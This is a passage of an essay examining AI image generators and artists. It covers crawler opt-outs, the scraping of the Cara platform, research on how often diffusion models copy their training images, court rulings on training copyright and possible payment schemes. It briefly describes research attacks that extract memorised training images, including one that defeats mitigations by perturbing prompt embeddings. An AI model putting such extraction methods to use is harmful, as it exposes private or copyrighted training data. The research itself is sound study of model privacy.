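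In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues measured how easily artists can keep AI crawlers off their websites. They surveyed 203 artists, examined 1,182 artists' websites, and set up two sites that told AI crawlers to stay away, then logged the visitors for six months.

Of the artists surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt, the file that carries such instructions. Over 97% wanted a way to block crawlers, but that figure may be too high because the respondents, as in the earlier Glaze survey, came through artists' own networks and probably dislike AI more than the average artist. They probably also know more about defences, in which case the 59% is too low.

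Artists who know about robots.txt often can't edit it. ArtStation, which hosted about a fifth of the websites, doesn't let them. Squarespace offered a single button to turn AI crawlers away, and 49 of the 293 artists there had pressed it. An opponent of Lam could take this to mean that most artists don't much mind the crawlers. But 75% of the artists who had just learned about robots.txt said they would probably use it, though people often don't follow through on what they say in surveys. Some of the 244 who hadn't pressed the button must not have known it was there, but nobody has counted how many.

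The crawlers complied more often than artists expected. Nine visited the test sites unprompted, and seven followed the instructions in the file, including the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl use to gather training data. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but took the pages anyway. Programs that fetch pages when a chatbot user asks for them complied much less often. Of 23 such crawlers run by outside companies, only one read the file and followed it.

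An opt-out works fairly well against a large company whose crawler identifies itself, provided the artist controls the website and names the right crawler. Liu and colleagues tracked 24 crawler names, and Squarespace's opt-out button covered ten of them. If a fan reposts the picture on another site, that site's settings apply. Developers expect each owner to keep track of every developer, even though they say they can't trace a picture to its owner.

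Artists who moved to a site that refuses AI training on their behalf haven't been safe from scraping either. Cara, a platform founded by the photographer Zhang Jingna, has 1.5 million registered users and puts "NoAI" tags on its pages, which ask crawlers not to use the pictures for training. Nanda (2026) reported in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* that scrapers copied pictures from Cara three times in August 2026. The first scraper, who went by "Heft", took over 12 million images and left Zhang with a few thousand dollars in server fees. He had thought he was free to use the pictures to develop new models. When he saw how upset people were, he apologised, deleted the data and began helping Zhang build a tool for finding scraped work.

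A copycat with no scraping experience then did it again with help from generative AI and posted the results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They were still there in late August despite many requests to remove them.

The Cara scrapers were individuals, so the episode doesn't contradict what Liu and colleagues found about large companies. But LAION's founders were volunteers too, and companies trained on what they collected. One defender of the scrapers wrote that people who don't want others to use their work shouldn't post it, but clients find most illustrators through the work they post.

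Website owners can also block crawlers outright, but this takes constant work. In *standing strong*, Edd Coates, who runs a database of video game interfaces, says he already had blocking software from Cloudflare. Scrapers got around it by spreading their requests over many addresses, and he was spending a couple of hours every few days finding them.

ArtStation already used captcha-style tests to screen automated visitors when Liu and colleagues checked. Foley (2026) reported in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* that the site was also acting against AI art in September 2026, though some artists thought there was an easier solution. Restricting AI-generated pictures on a gallery wouldn't in itself stop anyone from copying human-made ones.

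OpenAI offered to let copyright holders keep their characters out of its video generator, Sora 2. In response, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis states in a footnote that the Copyright Act has no "it's not infringement if you didn't tell me not to" exception. That is correct, but it doesn't settle whether training is fair use. If it is, American developers don't need permission and an opt-out is a courtesy. Otherwise they need permission, and an artist's failure to opt out doesn't provide it.

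The moral argument from silence holds only if artists had a fair chance to object. An artist on Squarespace who knew about the button for opting out of AI crawling had that chance, at least with companies whose crawlers obey it. Artists who had portfolios on ArtStation, or whose pictures other people had reposted, mostly did not.

### Artists who want the tools

Timm and colleagues wrote their submission for the Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry into AI, with help from Derek Slater of Proteus Strategies, and invited other artists who use generative AI to sign it. They said they benefit "tremendously" from the tools and were not interested in using them to replicate existing works. They described their art as a craft in which AI assists with parts of the process.

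Their main worry was that a strict reading of copyright would leave them with worse tools, because a generator needs a broad and varied supply of material, including public web pages. They wanted the law to deal with infringing pictures one at a time. They argued that nobody restricts synthesizers or photocopiers just because some people misuse them. They also complained that artists who work with new technology attract legal threats merely because what they do is unfamiliar.

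The synthesizer is a weak comparison because its makers didn't need other musicians' recordings to build it. A sampler, which plays back pieces of existing records, is closer, and musicians routinely pay to use samples. The synthesizer and photocopier comparisons are both about what people do with a finished machine, but Lam objects to how developers made their AI models.

The worry about quality is more serious, because requiring permission would disadvantage people who are also artists. A generator trained on licensed pictures would meet Lam and Ishihara's objection. How much worse it would be for someone like Timm would depend partly on how many artists agreed to take part. The signatories could start by licensing their own work, but they would still be asking for everyone else's, and the benefit they get from a tool doesn't show that other artists have agreed to help build it.

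## What the evidence shows on copying, law and money

Lam and the defenders of image generators also disagree about facts. Since 2022, researchers and judges have examined several of these disputes, including whether generated pictures are copies.

### Copying

The garbled signatures that Lam pointed to in Lensa's portraits suggest that the training data included signed paintings, but the signatures didn't have to come from any single painting.

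The stock photo agency Getty Images had stronger evidence of this type, because millions of its preview pictures carry the same watermark text. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with legible watermarks from Getty or its subsidiary iStock. CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* reports that an English court found that some of these outputs infringed Getty's trade marks. A legible watermark shows whose pictures the developer used, but the picture underneath may still be new.

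To show that a model copied a particular work, someone has to compare its output with the original. Somepalli and colleagues did this in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022). They gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions from its training data and used copy-detection software to compare the results with 12 million training pictures. About 1.9% of the results scored above their threshold for a likely copy. They may have missed many copies, since they checked only 12 million of the roughly 2 billion pictures the model had trained on. But training captions are more likely to produce copies than the prompts people normally type.

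Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues went looking for the worst cases in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They took the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. A different random start normally gives a different image, so they suspected memorisation when at least ten of the 500 came out nearly the same. They then measured the distance between the output x and the training picture y, each written as n numbers between 0 and 1:

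d(x, y) = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n )

They counted a distance below 0.15 as a copy. Ninety-four pictures met that threshold, and checking by eye brought the total to 109, or about one in 3,200 of the pictures they tried. Most of the 109 had at least a hundred duplicates in the training data. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person, and many of the others were product shots, logos and posters.

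These odds favour the defenders when an illustrator's drawing is on the web only once or twice, but they are less reassuring for someone like Greg Rutkowski, whose fans repost his paintings. Models can sometimes reproduce images that aren't duplicated, too. Carlini and colleagues also tried to extract 500 unusual pictures from Google's Imagen model and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the training data.

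More recent work helps explain why copying is rare. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin, Biroli and Mézard trained models on different numbers of face photographs. The models all began producing good faces after about the same amount of training. They began copying later, after a delay that grew in proportion to the number of photographs. A developer with an enormous collection can therefore stop training well before copying starts. The experiments used small greyscale images, so they are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often a commercial generator copies.

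Two other papers from 2025 are less favourable to developers. Engineers had tried to stop memorised pictures from appearing by disabling the parts of a model that seemed to produce them. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues showed that small changes to the numbers representing the prompt could bring the pictures back. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues recovered 698 training pictures from a model that builds an image in successive steps instead of removing noise. That model was trained on a much smaller collection, about 1.3 million photographs, which makes copying more likely. Even so, a low rate of copying in Stable Diffusion doesn't guarantee a low rate in generators with a different design.

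Near-exact copies aren't Lam's main worry, and none of these counts includes imitations of style. Casper and colleagues tested style imitation in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023). They prompted Stable Diffusion to imitate 70 professional digital artists, then used CLIP, the model that LAION used for filtering, to identify which artist each picture imitated. CLIP was right 81% of the time, compared with under 2% for random guessing. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use part of CLIP to process prompts, so the two models may share associations that a human viewer wouldn't notice. Even so, the result supports Lam's argument about identity much better than the signatures do.

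### What the courts have decided

Sarah Andersen, Karla Ortiz and other artists brought *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the lawsuit closest to Lam's complaint. In 2023, Judge William Orrick refused to dismiss a claim that Stability AI copied pictures for training. In August 2024, he also found it plausible that the model is itself an infringing copy, and that distributing it amounts to distributing the artists' works. Both of these later theories depend on whether the model contains the works in some form, according to NYU JIPEL, a law journal. Orrick left that question for summary judgment, when a judge can decide issues on the evidence without a trial.

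The memorisation experiments give the artists limited support, because recovering 109 heavily duplicated pictures doesn't show that Ortiz's paintings can be recovered. Orrick has not yet ruled on fair use, and a quick ruling is unlikely. In September 2026 he granted the artists' request for more time and moved the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At that hearing he will also consider whether the plaintiffs can represent other artists.

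In November 2025 the English High Court rejected the idea that Stable Diffusion is a copy of the works it was trained on, finding that the model does not contain or store them (Latham & Watkins, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, 2025). Getty therefore lost its main remaining copyright claim. It had already withdrawn its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025), so the court did not decide whether training there without permission would be lawful.

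A week later, by contrast, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's language models were copies inside those models. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the German case involved lyrics that the chatbot could repeat. Getty has since obtained permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. Getty is also suing in California over more than 12 million photographs. In April 2026 a judge let most of that case proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

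In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued over an earlier step, LAION's download of one preview picture to check it against its caption. A Hamburg appeal court ruled against him in December 2025. It agreed that LAION had made a copy without permission, but found that two exceptions for text and data mining covered the copy, one for anybody and one for scientific research. It also found that LAION counted as a research organisation even though commercial companies later used the list.

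The general exception does not apply if the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. Kneschke's picture agency had banned automated programs from its website, but the ban was written in ordinary language. According to the official summary in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the appeal court held that Kneschke had not shown that software could read a ban written that way in 2021. The reasoning may help owners whose pictures were downloaded more recently, since software has become far better at reading ordinary language.

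The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reported that the presiding judge confirmed the download was a copy but said the court might have to refer questions to the EU's top court. Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) called a referral likely. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for the decision. Even a final win for Kneschke would not settle whether Stability AI could train on the pictures, because the case concerns how LAION made its list.

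American judges have said more about training, but not yet in a case about image generators. To decide whether copying is fair use, they weigh its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the Claude language model was fair use. He did not extend this to the library of pirated books that Anthropic had kept partly for other purposes. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* reports that he stressed this distinction again. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training.

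In the first American appeals ruling on AI training, however, the Third Circuit held in September 2026 that Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of Thomson Reuters' legal summaries when it trained a competing search engine, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross's product found existing court opinions and did not generate anything. The court emphasised that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

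The US Copyright Office came fairly close to Lam's position in May 2025, in the third part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, though its opinion doesn't bind judges. The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. It thought that defence weakest for companies that use vast numbers of works to sell competing material, especially if they obtained the works illegally. It also rejected the comparison with human learners, reasoning much as Ishihara and Lam do that people keep imperfect impressions filtered through their own personalities, while training starts from exact copies.

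More importantly for illustrators, the Office said that large numbers of new pictures in the same style could count as harm to an artist's market even if none of them copied a particular work, though it acknowledged that this theory was new. Alsup rejected the equivalent argument about books, which he compared to complaining that schools teach children to write. Artists will have a legal route for the injury Lam describes if judges side with the Office, but will have to rely much more on memorisation or on how the developer obtained its copies if judges side with Alsup.

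A court can find training lawful without answering Lam's moral claim. In Kneschke's case, any person could read the agency's ban on bots. LAION's software couldn't act on the ban, which mattered under the German statute, but the agency had still refused permission. Legal liability can also depend on something other than the compensation Lam wants for creators. If Anthropic had bought one second-hand copy of each book, it would have avoided the piracy claim, but the authors would have received nothing from those sales.

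### What artists might be paid

The Bartz settlement is the largest payment so far in this dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved $1.5 billion for 482,460 books on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). That is about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees, costs and any publisher's share. Some authors objected that the law allows up to $150,000 per work. The court answered that a trial was risky and that even a huge verdict might not survive, as the Authors Guild explained.

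Anthropic paid to settle claims over its past copying, and those claims were strong because the copying involved piracy. The settlement does not license future training, and authors can still sue over what Claude produces. It also excluded books whose owners had not registered them with the Copyright Office in time. Under the same terms, an illustrator who had posted 50 drawings without registering them would have received nothing.

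The settlement also bears on David Holz's excuse that nobody could trace the owners of pictures. The administrator's notices reached potential owners of 99.5% of the books, and by April 2026 people had claimed 91.3% of them. Administration cost an estimated $15 million, or about $31 a book. Finding owners was evidently possible once a company had to pay for it, but books have ISBNs and publishers, which make their owners easier to trace. At $31 each, tracing the owners of the 2 billion pictures behind Stable Diffusion would cost about $62 billion.

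How much an artist receives depends heavily on the payment rule. Suppose two illustrators each have 50 pictures on LAION's list. Users type one illustrator's name 93,000 times, the figure Ishihara and Lam gave for Rutkowski, and never type the other's. If Lensa's $29 million were split equally across all 5.85 billion entries, and not just the 2 billion pictures used for Stable Diffusion, it would pay about half a cent per picture, or 25 cents to each illustrator.

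Lensa's customers didn't type artists' names, so this estimate of payment by name uses a hypothetical generator with the same revenue. If it set aside a tenth of that revenue for the artists its users named, and users named artists 10 million times, an artist would earn 29 cents each time their name was used.

The third option is a licence price set beforehand. In the Reuters report *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (2024), Paul and Tong found that the stock picture company Freepik had licensed most of its archive for 2 to 4 cents an image, while other sellers could get $1 or $2.

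| Payment rule | Illustrator nobody names | Illustrator named 93,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of $29 million | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| A tenth of revenue, shared by use of names | $0 | $26,970 |
| Licence at 3 cents a picture | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Licence at $1 a picture | $50 | $50 |
| Bartz rate of $3,000 a work | $150,000 | $150,000 |

At 3 cents each, 2 billion pictures would have cost Stability AI $60 million, which a company valued at $1 billion could perhaps have raised. At $1 each, they would have cost $2 billion, twice the company's value, so it would have had to train on far fewer. At the Bartz rate, they would have cost $6 trillion. Lam therefore probably can't have both large payments per picture and a licensed generator trained on billions of pictures.

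Artists can refuse a licence, which is an advantage the table can't show, and a famous artist can hold out for more than $1 a picture. Payment by name, without a right to refuse, would give the famous artist the most money, but in exchange for the use of her identity that Lam objects to.

The licensing fee may also never reach the artist. When a stock site licenses its archive, the site collects the fee, and its contract with contributors determines what they get. A 2026 University of Amsterdam paper deals with this problem.

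### Lost work

One study of DeviantArt, the gallery site, found a 21% fall in postings by artists who don't use AI. That figure measures how much work artists display, so it doesn't show whether they lost business. An illustrator who stops posting because she fears scraping may have as many clients as before, and another may post more because she is no longer getting commissions. Withholding work can lose an illustrator future clients, but it could take a while to affect her income.

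Demirci, Hannane and Zhu came closer to measuring income in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025). They analysed nearly 1.4 million job posts on a large freelancing site from July 2021 to July 2023, comparing work that AI could do with work that depends more on manual skills. After the main image generators came out, posts for image-creation jobs fell 17% relative to the more manual work. The comparison helps rule out a general slump in freelancing, though some clients may have moved to other sites or taken the work in-house. The data end before much better generators arrived, so the figure may well be too low for 2026.

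*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed individual freelancers on the site Upwork, so it could measure changes in pay that counts of advertised jobs don't capture. After the release of DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, freelancers in design, image editing and art took on 3.7% fewer jobs a month and earned 9.4% less than freelancers in less exposed fields. The paper's main analysis, which covered work exposed to ChatGPT, found no clear evidence that a record of high-quality work protected freelancers.

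An illustrator who had been earning $2,000 a month would lose $188 a month from a 9.4% drop, and the 25 cents from an equal split would offset almost none of that. Upwork freelancers often do small jobs such as logos and retouching, so the estimate may not apply to a storyboard artist at a game studio.

These studies support Lam's claim that generators compete with artists for paid work. They give less support to his demand for consent, because an illustrator loses the same commission whether the client switches to Adobe Firefly or Stable Diffusion. If every developer had licensed every picture, artists would have earned some licence income and perhaps faced weaker generators, but many would probably still have lost jobs.
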